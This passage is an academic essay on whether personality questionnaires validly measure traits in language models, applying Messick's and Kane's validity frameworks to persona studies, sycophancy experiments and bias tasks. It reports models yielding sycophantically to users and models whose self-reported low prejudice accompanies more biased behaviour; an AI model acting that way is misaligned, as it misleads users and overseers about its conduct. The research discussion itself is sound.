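Suppose a model infers from the animal-shelter description that the person is kind. It then rates the person high on valuing cooperation and, in a separate prompt with the same description, low on getting into fights. Across fifty descriptions, agreeableness scores will correlate negatively with aggression scores. For this to happen, the model must draw roughly the same inference from a description each time and be able to predict how kind people answer questionnaires, but it need not have any level of agreeableness of its own.

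A simple equation shows how separate the two matters are. Let the score of model m, playing character p, be

Sₘₚ = μ + Mₘ + Pₚ + eₘₚ

where μ is the overall average, Mₘ is what the model contributes whichever character it plays, Pₚ is what the character contributes whichever model plays it, and eₘₚ is everything else. If one model plays all the characters, Mₘ is the same number for every respondent and can't affect a correlation. If many models answer without a character, Pₚ drops out instead. A correlation of .90 over characters is therefore compatible with any correlation at all over models.

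*Stable Personas* (2026) had models play assigned characters and found that the character accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores and the choice of model for 0.3 per cent. When observers rated the characters instead, the figures were 89.5 and 2.6 per cent. Suppose two questionnaires both had the first breakdown, the characters' contributions to them were perfectly correlated, and the remaining 7.4 per cent was noise. The pooled scores would correlate .926 if the models' contributions were also perfectly correlated, and .920 if they were perfectly negatively correlated. Nobody could tell from the pooled correlation whether the models that score high on one questionnaire also score high on the other. The shares depend on how different the assigned characters are, and fifty people distinguished by hobbies and favourite foods would probably account for less than 92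 per cent. But each of Serapio-García's correlations comes from a single model, so differences between models cannot affect it, whatever the shares are.

The large gap between base and tuned models also suggests that the correlations come from following the prompt. A base model has not been trained to follow a request to match a description, so its 1,250 respondents may hardly differ systematically. Serapio-García and colleagues observe that the validity results improved along with models' scores on reading comprehension and reasoning, and suggest that the same mechanisms help a model follow instructions and emulate a personality. This seems right, and it means the correlations measure how consistently a model portrays the person it has been told to portray.

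The same researchers also had four of the models write social media posts. The 2,250 prompts now set a trait directly at one of nine levels, using phrases such as "extremely anxious". Software then rated the personality expressed in the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with these ratings, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. The researchers concluded that the questionnaires predict behaviour.

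The phrase "extremely anxious" preceded both the questionnaire and the posts, so the prompt could plausibly account for most of the .67 correlation between them. If the prompted level is the only thing that connects two measures, their correlation is the product of each one's correlation with that level. In eleven of the twelve models whose traits the researchers set this way, the prompted level correlated .80 or more on average with the questionnaire score. For the four models that wrote posts, it correlated .68 to .82 on average with the personality in the posts. Two correlations of .80 would give .80 × .80 = .64. This is only a rough check, because the researchers calculated these correlations over different subsets of the prompts.

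This is good evidence for some purposes, but it isn't evidence about the personality of GPT-4o. A company that wants a cheerful assistant, for example, may care only whether a cheerful prompt produces cheerful posts and whether a questionnaire can show that the prompt has worked.

### Comparing separate models

Someone who uses personality scores to choose between chatbots needs to know whether a model that scores higher than another also behaves differently. To find out, researchers have to compare models without assigned characters.

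In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour. They studied sexism, racism and morality instead of the Big Five, and paired an established questionnaire for each with a task like those people give to chatbots. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women and compared how often gender-stereotyped words occurred. For racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race and checked whether white users got better-off ones. For morality, they had the models advise people facing dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

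Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores had higher racism scores (.47), and those that put more weight on authority scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view of women as pure and in need of protection (.43). Models that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37). But the questionnaires did not predict behaviour. The correlations between scores and tasks were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so the models that scored as least prejudiced tended to behave worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women.

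Jung and colleagues' sample is small, so even the expected correlations among questionnaires have little statistical support. If the 17 models were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about .48 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the three did. But the models aren't independent, since twelve of them belong to three families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen).

Some of the scores were also unreliable. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Random error of this kind would pull a correlation towards zero, but it wouldn't normally make a positive one strongly negative.

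Jung and colleagues offer a more likely reason for the negative correlations. To respond to an item such as "Women are too easily offended", a model has to give an opinion directly on a sensitive subject, which may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter doesn't. They also noticed that larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but recommend neighbourhoods more unequally, so something that changes with size could lower the scores and separately worsen the behaviour. Comparing different models removes the influence of assigned characters, but size and training could still affect both scores and behaviour, and 17 models are too few to distinguish their effects.

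Contreras also compared separate models and found almost no relation between their self-descriptions and readers' ratings. The requests were equally ordinary, from writing the opening of a fairy tale to saying how many litter boxes two cats need. One asked for a realistically detailed thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence, which tests whether a model helps or refuses. Contreras had written the questionnaire specifically for chatbots, so replacing human items with more suitable ones doesn't seem to be enough to make self-descriptions agree with other people's ratings.

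### What users notice

*Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether self-report scales can measure the personality a designer gives a chatbot. The chatbots' self-reports diverged from the personalities people perceived when talking to them.

How well self-reports correlate with other measures seems to depend on the setting. Lin reports that self-reports match the assigned profile, but in task-based dialogue they correlate mostly weakly with users' impressions of the chatbot's personality and with the quality of the interaction. They do correlate, to varying degrees, with raters' impressions of creative stories. Lin calls this "nomological instability", because a link that changes with the setting can't yet serve as a law. Serapio-García's correlation of .67 with the personality in status updates fits the same pattern. A character can talk about moods and plans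 in a status update, but a chatbot helping someone with a task has less occasion to show neuroticism.

### Agreeable characters who disobey

In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) ran two psychology experiments on models with assigned personalities. In the Ultimatum Game, one player decides how to split ten dollars and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the Milgram experiment, an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. At 315 volts, the learner pounds on the wall and stops responding. The shocks are fake, but human participants don't know this.

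In earlier research, people who were more agreeable or more open were more willing to accept unfair offers, and people who were more agreeable or more conscientious gave stronger shocks. Zakazov and colleagues used the same kind of adjectives as Serapio-García and colleagues to set models' personalities, and confirmed with a 300-item questionnaire that the models' scores followed the prompt.

For the Milgram experiment, the model continued a story about a character called the Teacher, whose traits the prompt described. The experiment gets more severe level by level, and the researchers recorded the level at which the Teacher quit, over fifty runs for each personality:

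| Model | Least agreeable | No personality set | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

The agreeable Teachers quit earlier in all three models, the opposite of the human result. In GPT-4o, they all quit before the learner began pounding on the wall. Conscientiousness made no significant difference. In the Ultimatum Game, more agreeable characters accepted more unfair offers, as more agreeable people do, but more open characters accepted fewer, in all seven models tested.

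The adjectives may explain the reversal. Serapio-García's list of words for high agreeableness includes both "altruistic" and "cooperative", which conflict in the Milgram experiment because cooperating with the experimenter means hurting the learner. The human participants apparently expressed their agreeableness by complying. The models wrote agreeable Teachers who worried about the learner and apologised, and Zakazov and colleagues remark that agreeableness seemed to determine how good or evil the Teacher was. That is a reasonable reading of "agreeable" in a story, but it doesn't match how agreeable people behaved in the laboratory.

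Zakazov and colleagues' comparison has two weaknesses. It takes the human pattern for the Milgram experiment from a single study, and the models described what a character did, which may differ from what they would do themselves when a user gives a harmful order. The May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o also responded differently to the same prompted personalities, so these numbers may not hold for later models.

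### One failed prediction, read three ways

Agreeable people tend to go along with others, so agreeableness scores should predict sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon its own answer in favour of the user's. Han and colleagues tested this in twelve tuned models. Each model judged a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then judged it again after reading a user's opposing opinion. Agreeableness scores predicted changes of answer weakly or not at all.

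Their other predictions, about risk-taking, stereotyping and honesty, did little better. About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82 per cent of its links in the human direction.

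By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, the fault could lie with the study, the supposed law or the questionnaire. There is good reason to suspect the study, because Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, over runs that differed in temperature, random seed and general instructions. The questionnaire and the task took place in different conversations, connected only by these shared settings, so they tested whether a model gives way more under the settings that make it describe itself as more agreeable. This analysis would miss a consistent difference between models, such as one being both more agreeable and more sycophantic than another.

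Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, repaired part of the design by putting the questionnaire and task into one conversation, so that a model could see its own answers when it acted. They tested eleven models on four tasks. Big Five scores still did not predict behaviour. Of 88 correlations, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and only one had the expected sign. In people, correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed .20, and a single model's 54 runs could easily miss a correlation of that size. But even the best average correlations across all eleven models were only .06 or .07 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty.

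The researchers also tried a questionnaire about intentions, based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions towards a specific act predict whether they perform it. Intentions correlated .47 with sycophancy when both were measured in the same conversation, but −.07 when they were measured in separate conversations. How far a model gave way after the questionnaire was also unrelated overall to how far it gave way without it (−.02), and in several models the relation was strongly negative. The questionnaire had apparently changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A shared conversation therefore lets one measure influence the other, but the two are too loosely connected when measured in separate conversations.

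The study's flaws are part of the explanation, but they don't explain why Big Five scores failed to predict behaviour when intentions succeeded. Perhaps the law is wrong for chatbots, and an agreeable one is kind without being deferential. Han and colleagues' experiment with assigned personalities fits this idea, because telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. The Teachers who defied the experimenter for the learner's sake also fit it.

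The remaining possibility is that the questionnaire doesn't measure agreeableness in models at all, and the score only shows which words a model applies to itself or its assigned character. The existing results can't rule this out. A researcher who prefers to revise the law could predict that, when no character is assigned, models with higher agreeableness scores will be kinder to third parties but no more likely to give in to users. Testing this on models that played no part in suggesting the revision would separate the two explanations, because if the score only reflects word choice, there is no reason to expect higher-scoring models to be kinder.

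### Which links hold

Correlations between questionnaires match the trait's predictions best. They are strong when a tuned model plays many characters, and across separate models they at least have the right signs. An assigned trait also affects the style of a model's writing as predicted, when the prompt names the trait and the writing task allows the model to express it. Traits are mostly unrelated to what models choose or recommend, and some of the relationships are the opposite of those predicted. Openness lowered acceptance of unfair offers, agreeable characters obeyed less, and models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to behave worse.

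For most of the strong correlations, the prompts for both measurements contained the same text, either a description of a character or the model's earlier answers. Shared text doesn't guarantee a correlation, as Han's agreeable personas show, but few correlations remained without it.

Kocielnik and colleagues report the clearest exception. Models rated their attitude towards expressing confidence accurately, then answered factual questions and stated their confidence twice. Attitude and behaviour correlated at .67 within a conversation and .53 across separate ones. But when the researchers pooled all the tasks, only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the one model that had done well in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

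Another link held across conversations but was negative. Under settings where a model expressed a stronger intention to categorise people without bias, it made more stereotyped associations, with a correlation of −.59 within one conversation and −.66 across two. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That interpretation is generous, because the typical human correlation they cite between stated and implicit attitudes is weakly positive, about .15 to .25. The stereotyped associations were almost perfectly consistent between conversations (.98), so the model had a stable tendency, but one that ran opposite to its stated intentions.

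## Messick's single validity: evidence, values and consequences

Cronbach and Meehl added construct validity to the older kinds of validity without replacing them, and for years testers chose among the kinds according to the test. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) describes the usual division: content validity for school achievement tests, and predictive correlations for employment tests. Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, thought this was a mistake. He argued in a 1989 handbook chapter, and more briefly in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), that there is only one kind of validity, and that it covers both what a score means and what people do with it.

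### Why content and prediction are not enough

Suppose a panel of teachers agrees that every question in a history exam is about history. This doesn't show what a low score means, because some pupils may do badly because they find the questions hard to read. Nor is it enough that the exam predicts university grades, since poor readers may get lower grades too. Messick includes both kinds of evidence in what he calls construct validity, and the tester has to weigh them together with everything else that bears on the meaning of the score.

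Validity in this sense is a judgement about how a score is interpreted, and it comes in degrees. It isn't a property of the test, because a score depends on the respondent and the setting as well as the items. Research with people therefore can't validate an interpretation of a chatbot's BFI-2 scores. But Messick doesn't rule out chatbots as respondents. He uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, and says that scores can describe groups, situations, institutions and even objects.

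In a later paper, which Hathcoat (2013) quotes in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, Messick says that constructs are fallible attempts to capture traits that exist independently of us, but that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality. So a researcher could follow Messick and call a model agreeable because the word summarises its behaviour well, without first deciding whether anything inside the model corresponds to agreeableness.

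Messick doesn't require any single kind of evidence. When the sample is too small or the criterion too unreliable for a useful study of prediction, he lets the tester rely more on other evidence, as long as the tester can justify the gap. This exception covers only studies that couldn't tell the tester much. A defender of model trait scores might invoke it because there are few independent models to compare and readers' ratings of chatbots are noisy. But several groups have now compared models' scores with their behaviour, and the exception doesn't justify leaving out the disappointing results.

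### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick names two faults, and a test can have both. It may cover too little of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. For example, an agreeableness questionnaire with items only about courtesy would not measure how a chatbot treats people outside the conversation. A test's scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance.

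Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Difficult wording makes a history score too low, while a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test scores too high. What counts as irrelevant depends on how the tester defines the construct. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes it.

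The training that makes chatbots polite raises the same problem. It contaminates the agreeableness score if it only changes how a model describes itself. But if the model becomes kinder in everything it does, the training is the source of its agreeableness, much as upbringing may be for a person. So showing that training raised the score is not enough to show that the score is invalid.

### Six aspects and five sources

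Messick recognised only one validity but distinguished six aspects of it, mainly so that testers wouldn't overlook any. His influence is clear in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish jointly. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and lists five sources of evidence. The table shows how these sources correspond to Messick's aspects.

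| Messick's aspect | What the tester has to show | Source in the 2014 Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items are relevant and cover the important parts of the construct | Test content |
| Substantive | Respondents arrive at their answers in the way the theory says | Response processes |
| Structural | The scoring fits the way the parts of the construct hang together | Internal structure |
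| Generalizability | The score means the same across tasks, occasions, settings and groups | None of its own |
| External | The score relates to other measures and to behaviour as the theory predicts | Relations to other variables |
| Consequential | The value implications of the interpretation and the effects of using the score are acceptable | Consequences of testing |

The structural aspect of validity is easy to miss. A questionnaire score is usually an average, so a high answer to one item offsets a low answer to another. A model that describes itself as very courteous and very suspicious can get the same agreeableness score as one that is moderate on both. Averaging is reasonable if courtesy and trust are interchangeable signs of one trait, but otherwise it hides an important difference between the two models.

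AERA, APA and NCME require the tester to support each claim that an interpretation depends on. Different interpretations depend on different claims, so not every interpretation needs all five sources of evidence. They also say that anyone who proposes an interpretation that the test's developer did not support is responsible for providing the evidence. Soto and John developed the BFI-2 for people, so a researcher who gives it to a model can't rely on their evidence.

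### An agreeableness score under the five sources

Lin applies the five sources to language models. He doesn't discuss any one trait under all five, but most of his points are relevant to agreeableness.

The usual questionnaire items fit language models poorly. Lin's example is "I worry about the future". Anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a self that persists and a body that a threat can harm, and nobody has established that language models have these. Agreeableness items presuppose a social life. The BFI-2 includes "has a forgiving nature" and "starts arguments with others". Forgiving requires the ability to remember an injury, but many chatbots start each conversation with no record of the last one. They also seldom start conversations or arguments. A model can still choose a number from 1 to 5, but its low rating for starting arguments may reflect a lack of opportunity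 rather than its disposition.

The items may also be in the training data, since Lin points out that Big Five items appear word for word in text that developers collect from the web. In Messick's reading test, familiarity with the passage raises the score. A personality item has no correct answer to memorise, so familiarity is more likely to make the answers more coherent. A model trained on many papers and web pages about agreeableness has learned which items belong together, and can reproduce that pattern whether or not it has the trait. Lin reports that models' coherence on well-known inventories can disappear when the prompts use unfamiliar wording.

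Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because models answered Contreras's chatbot items very consistently even though the items were new. New items are a good way to exclude memorised answers, but they don't ensure that the score measures the trait.

Socially desirable answering is harder to exclude. Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that human raters prefer. Lin says that this can make a model agree with statements or give the answers people approve of. Balanced keying cancels the effect of agreeing, but not the effect of giving approved answers. A respondent that always gives the admirable answer chooses 5 for "has a forgiving nature" and 1 for the reverse-keyed "starts arguments with others". After reversal both count as 5, so the score is the highest possible. On this trait, the admirable answer is nearly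 always the high-scoring one.

The same habit can distort the internal structure. If a model rates itself near the top on every admirable quality, items for different traits rise and fall together, and factor analysis finds one general dimension instead of the five found in people. α can then be very high. Lin also describes a result from researchers who added detailed scenarios, each with a choice of actions, to the usual self-descriptions. Agreeableness then had a strong negative correlation with the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, as personality theory predicts. A respondent that simply prefers the nicer option would be expected to show the same correlation, so the result can't separate the two explanations.

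Evidence about response processes, meaning how a respondent arrives at an answer, ought to help here. Psychologists collect it by asking people to think aloud or by timing their answers. Lin regards the difference between people and models as a basic threat to validity, because a model produces "I feel anxious in social situations" by predicting text from statistical patterns and not through anything like felt anxiety. I think this is too quick, because every output of a language model is a prediction of text, including its correct answers to arithmetic problems. Calling an answer a prediction therefore doesn't identify which internal computations determined it, and some of those computations might also govern how the model treats users. A researcher needs little evidence about process to claim only that models with high scores write more considerate replies, but a great deal to claim that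 a model cares about people.

Evidence from relations to other variables is somewhat stronger for agreeableness than for the other traits. In Zou and colleagues' study of chatbots, self-reports mostly correlated weakly with users' impressions, but Lin notes that agreeableness was the one consistent exception. Users apparently noticed something in a task-based conversation that was also reflected in the questionnaire scores. However, the disobedience of agreeable Teachers in the Milgram experiment and the weak link between agreeableness and sycophancy count against the validity of the agreeableness scores.

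Generalizability matters more for language models than one would expect from the Standards, which don't list it separately. Lin cites work in which models' personality profiles changed when the answer options were labelled with letters instead of numbers, or when the scale was reversed. In another study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable for about four months and across two versions, but a prompt that assigned it a character could shift them. Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated tests agree almost perfectly, but that setting may be the least like ordinary use. Any update can also change a model's behaviour, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

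The last source is consequences, and Lin is mainly concerned with those for research. Someone might test a general-purpose chatbot while it plays members of an ethnic group, then report its scores as that group's personality. This would present a stereotype from the training data as a psychological finding.

### How much evidence a claim needs

Lin orders the uses of language models in psychology from least to most demanding. In the first, the model is only a tool, for instance to judge how agreeable people are from their essays. The researcher needs to show that the judgements are accurate and don't depend on the wording of the prompt. The second use, behavioural characterisation, claims that a model itself shows some pattern, such as agreeableness. The researcher needs evidence that the score measures the construct before giving the pattern a psychological label. The third, human simulation,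 adds a comparison with people. A model that plays agreeable characters should reproduce the distribution of agreeable people's answers, and continue to do so when the prompt format or the human sample changes. The last, cognitive modelling, treats the model's internal workings as a guide to how agreeableness operates in people, so the researcher needs evidence about those workings as well as the answers.

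Most papers that call a model agreeable make a claim of the second kind but offer evidence suited to the first or third. Lin says the requirements accumulate as the claims grow stronger, but simulation and characterisation are less neatly ordered than this implies, because a model can portray people accurately without having traits of its own. The order holds only if characterisation means describing what a model does under particular prompts, which is a weaker claim than saying it has a trait.

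### What a label adds to a score

Messick summarises his account in a table with two distinctions. A tester may want to interpret a score or use it, and may justify either by citing evidence or appraising consequences.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, relevance and utility |
| Consequences | Construct validity and value implications | Construct validity, relevance, utility, value implications and social consequences |

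A company that wants an agreeable chatbot to answer customers' complaints needs evidence that the score reflects agreeableness, that agreeableness matters for handling complaints, and that testing is worth the cost. It should also consider what the word "agreeable" implies and what will happen if it uses the score to choose chatbots. Construct validity appears in every cell of Messick's matrix because each of the other judgements depends on what the score means.

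Value implications are the least familiar part of the table. Messick argues that a label carries a judgement as well as a description, and that the evidence has to support both. "Agreeable", for example, is a compliment, but if the company called the same answers "deferential", it might have doubts about a chatbot with the same high score. Messick advises testers to look at a score from several value perspectives, because someone who dislikes the label will often think of a rival explanation that the person who chose it missed.

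Labels from psychiatry carry much stronger judgements. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models eleven questionnaires in Russian, including measures of anxiety, depression, hostility, attachment and the Dark Triad. They tested each model several times, mostly at different temperatures. Almost all the models scored high on neuroticism, and anxiety was more common than depression. Of the 21 models that completed the attachment questionnaire, 17 had a "secure" style, three were "fearful-avoidant" and one was "anxious-preoccupied". Scores on the general personality questionnaires were very stable across runs, while the anxiety and depression scores varied most.

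The researchers say that their terms are metaphorical, that the models have no human psyche, and that validating the profiles against behaviour was outside the scope of their work. Their anxiety scores may also describe an imagined human rather than the model, because the prompt began by telling the model that it was a human filling in a psychological questionnaire. When the researchers later asked the models to explain their answers, many described imagining a hypothetical, emotionally balanced person. These explanations fit the instruction, though the researchers acknowledge that they may not reflect how the models really chose.

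The lowest scores are just as hard to interpret. Fedorinina and colleagues report that one OpenAI model showed a "complete absence of symptoms", but one of the explanations they reproduce attributes identical zeros to a principle of not ascribing mental states without sufficient grounds. A row of zeros that could indicate good health in a patient may therefore reflect a model not claiming mental states it has no grounds to claim.

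One questionnaire included a Lie Scale, which counts answers that are too virtuous to be likely. Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on it. A psychologist would usually distrust a human respondent's other answers after such a score. The researchers instead interpret the raised scores as an effect of training models to be safe and considerate. Both interpretations could be right, but a bias toward favorable answers can't explain the whole profile, because it should have lowered neuroticism and hostility, and most models scored high on both.

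The depression questionnaires also agreed only weakly with one another. Their correlations ranged from .34 to .63, and just one was statistically significant. The anxiety questionnaires agreed more strongly, with correlations from .44 to .76, all significant. So there is little sign that the depression questionnaires measure a single thing in models that could be called depression, even if we set aside whether a model can be depressed.

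Fifteen volunteers filled in the questionnaires and gave the same ones to the chatbots they normally used. The two sets of scores correlated .63 overall, which Fedorinina and colleagues take as a sign that models partly align with their users. But they calculated the correlation across forty scales, and people and chatbots may both tend to score higher on some scales than on others. If so, any user's profile would correlate with any chatbot's. Pairing each user with somebody else's chatbot would test this, but the researchers report no such comparison. When they analysed the questionnaires separately, they found no significant association between users and chatbots on any of the anxiety and depression measures.

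Readers will still remember the labels. "Narcissist" suggests that a model will manipulate its users, "depressed" that it suffers or might make a lonely person feel worse, and "securely attached" that someone could safely rely on it. The study has no evidence for any of these claims. It warns that psychological labels encourage people to see chatbots as conscious, but it also suggests that such profiles could help match AI systems to individual users. Such matching would be a use in Messick's sense, and it would need evidence of relevance and utility that nobody has yet collected.

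### Do consequences belong in validity?

Cizek (2015) argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that Messick combined two questions that need separate answers: what a score means, and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Suppose an exam covers the school biology curriculum well. This supports reading its scores as knowledge of biology, but it doesn't justify a rule that denies a diploma to pupils who fail. If the rule persuaded more pupils to stay in school, that would be a good reason to keep it, but it wouldn't be evidence that the exam matched the curriculum. Strong evidence on one question can't make up for weak evidence on the other. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single overall judgement that Messick called for.

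He would use "validity" only for the meaning of scores. He would assess their use separately, with the methods that evaluators apply to public programmes, by looking at consequences, costs, alternatives to testing, and fairness. He would establish the meaning first, because it would be reckless to act on scores that nobody understands.

Messick had anticipated part of this objection. He holds that a harmful result counts against a score's validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement, such as needlessly difficult wording. If an employment test accurately measures a necessary skill and one group passes less often because fewer of its members have the skill, that is a problem for social policy. AERA, APA and NCME make the same distinction.

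Cizek describes a case of this kind. In an experiment, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. The men, whose arms were longer on average, were too cramped to work fast. Their higher failure rate showed that the test of packing speed partly measured arm length. Cizek considers such cases rare, while Messick thinks testers should look for them routinely. They disagree about how often consequences are informative, but hardly at all about the logic. Messick had earlier drawn a similar distinction in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), where he wrote that scientific evidence can show whether a test measures a characteristic adequately, while whether it is appropriate to use the test is an ethical question.

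Shepard defends the wider meaning of "valid" on different grounds. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that used intelligence tests to select employees. The tests excluded black applicants disproportionately, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the jobs. They may well have measured intelligence, but the court wanted tests that measured whether a person suited the job. Shepard argues that courts, parents and employers have since come to understand "valid" as "adequate for its purpose", and that experts would mislead them by quietly returning to a narrower sense. She calls Messick's table a mistake because it encouraged people to separate things he meant to keep together.

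For language models, Cizek's two questions are worth distinguishing in any report of results. A company can justify using a questionnaire to check whether a prompt for cheerfulness has worked without establishing what the scores indicate about the chatbot's own personality. If the company reports only that the questionnaire is "valid", readers will probably assume that it has answered both questions.

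But Cizek's view that using a score typically leaves its meaning unchanged is less safe for models than for people. If customers started choosing chatbots by their published agreeableness scores, developers would have a reason to train for high scores, and later models would learn from text that included the questionnaires and articles about which answers look best. A score that once had some connection with considerate behaviour could lose it within a generation of models. Teachers who drill their pupils for an exam cause a milder form of the same problem. If this happened to models, the consequences of testing would be evidence about what the score means, as Messick maintained, and someone who studied only the first generation of scores would miss that evidence.

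## Kane's chain of inferences from answers to decisions

Messick wants testers to weigh every kind of evidence together, but he gives them little guidance on where to start or when they have enough. Michael Kane offers a procedure, which he proposed in 1992, expanded in a 2006 handbook chapter and revised in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"* (Brennan, 2013) reduces it to two steps. The tester first states the claims that an interpretation or use of the scores involves, which Kane calls the interpretation/use argument, or IUA. The tester then evaluates those claims, and this evaluation is the validity argument.

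Stating the argument first shows which steps the evidence supports and which have no support. Without a stated argument, a researcher who calculates an α of .93 may treat it as support for whatever the paper concludes, when it supports only one step.

Kane takes the form of each step from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Suppose a nurse reads 39 °C on a thermometer and concludes that the patient has a fever. To take that step, the nurse relies on a general rule, called a warrant, that such readings indicate fever. The warrant needs evidence behind it, and it has exceptions, such as a patient who has just drunk hot tea.

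### An argument for deploying model A

Suppose a company is choosing between two chatbots, A and B, for its complaints desk. It gives both the BFI-2. A averages 4.4 on agreeableness and B averages 3.9, so the company deploys A. Kane's framework breaks this reasoning into four inferences, and the conclusion of each one is the starting point for the next.

| Inference | Conclusion | Warrant | What would defeat it |
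|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A scored 4.4 and B scored 3.9 | The scoring rule is appropriate, and the company applied it in the same way to both | The models declined different items, or the software misread some replies |
| Generalization | A would also outscore B with other acceptable wordings and on other occasions | The wordings and runs are a fair and large enough sample | The order of the two models changes with the wording |
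| Extrapolation | A will treat complaining customers more agreeably than B | Models with higher scores treat customers more agreeably | Scores don't predict how models treat customers |
| Decision | The company should deploy A | More agreeable treatment gives better results at an acceptable cost | Agreeable chatbots give in to unjustified claims, or B is better in some other way |

Kane compares such inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can be enough to undermine the conclusion, however strong the others are. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) infer from this that researchers should concentrate on the weakest points of an argument. Coefficient α concerns only the generalization from one set of items to similar items, which is seldom the weakest point.

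### From answers to a score

Scoring can determine the result when a language model answers a questionnaire. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires and told them to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. When a model declined an item or gave an unusable reply, they asked again, making up to five attempts in total. After this, 13 per cent of the answers were still missing. The figure was 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 38 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2.

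Shao and colleagues averaged only the items a model answered, whereas Sühr and colleagues recorded a refusal as "neutral". Both conventions are defensible, but they can rank two models differently. Suppose A gave the most agreeable answer (5) to eight of the twelve agreeableness items and declined the other four, while B answered all twelve and averaged 4.5. If the company averages only the answered items, A scores 5 and ranks above B. If it records refusals as neutral (3), A scores (8 × 5 + 4 × 3)/12 = 4.33 and ranks below B. The company therefore needs to justify its convention on grounds other than which chatbot it prefers.

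Models also decline some kinds of item much more than others. In Shao and colleagues' data, 27 per cent of the answers on emotional stability were missing, compared with less than 3.4 per cent of those on dominance. Models declined 17 per cent of items in English and 9 per cent in Chinese. When two models have answered different items, the difference between their averages may come from the items rather than the models.

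### Would another wording give the same result?

The company wants to know how the models would score on average over all acceptable versions of the test, including ones that word the instruction differently or label the options with letters. Kane calls this set of versions the universe of generalization. He regards generalization as necessary for almost every interpretation of a test score, because almost all interpretations go beyond the answers that the tester happened to collect.

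Cronbach later developed a method for checking this inference with several colleagues. It is called generalizability theory, and it divides a score into parts. For model m and wording w,

Xₘᵥᵥ = μ + Mₘ + Wᵥᵥ + Iₘᵥᵥ

where μ is the overall average and Mₘ is how far the model's own average, over all wordings, lies from it. Wᵥᵥ is the amount by which the wording raises or lowers every model's score. Iₘᵥᵥ is the interaction, the extra effect that this wording has on this model in particular. The company wants to compare the two models' values of M, but it observes scores that also contain W and I.

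The following numbers are invented. Let the variance of M, the real differences between models, be 0.10, and let the variance of I be 0.30. If the company averages each model's scores over n wordings, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30/n)

Real differences between models account for 0.10/0.40 = .25 of the variance in the averaged scores with one wording, and 0.10/0.111 = .90 with 27 wordings. If M and I follow normal distributions, one can also calculate how often the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models has the higher M.

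| Wordings averaged | Coefficient | Chance that the higher scorer is really higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | 67% |
| 3 | .50 | 75% |
| 9 | .75 | 83% |
| 27 | .90 | 90% |

A comparison based on a single wording is not much more accurate than tossing a coin, which would be right 50 per cent of the time.

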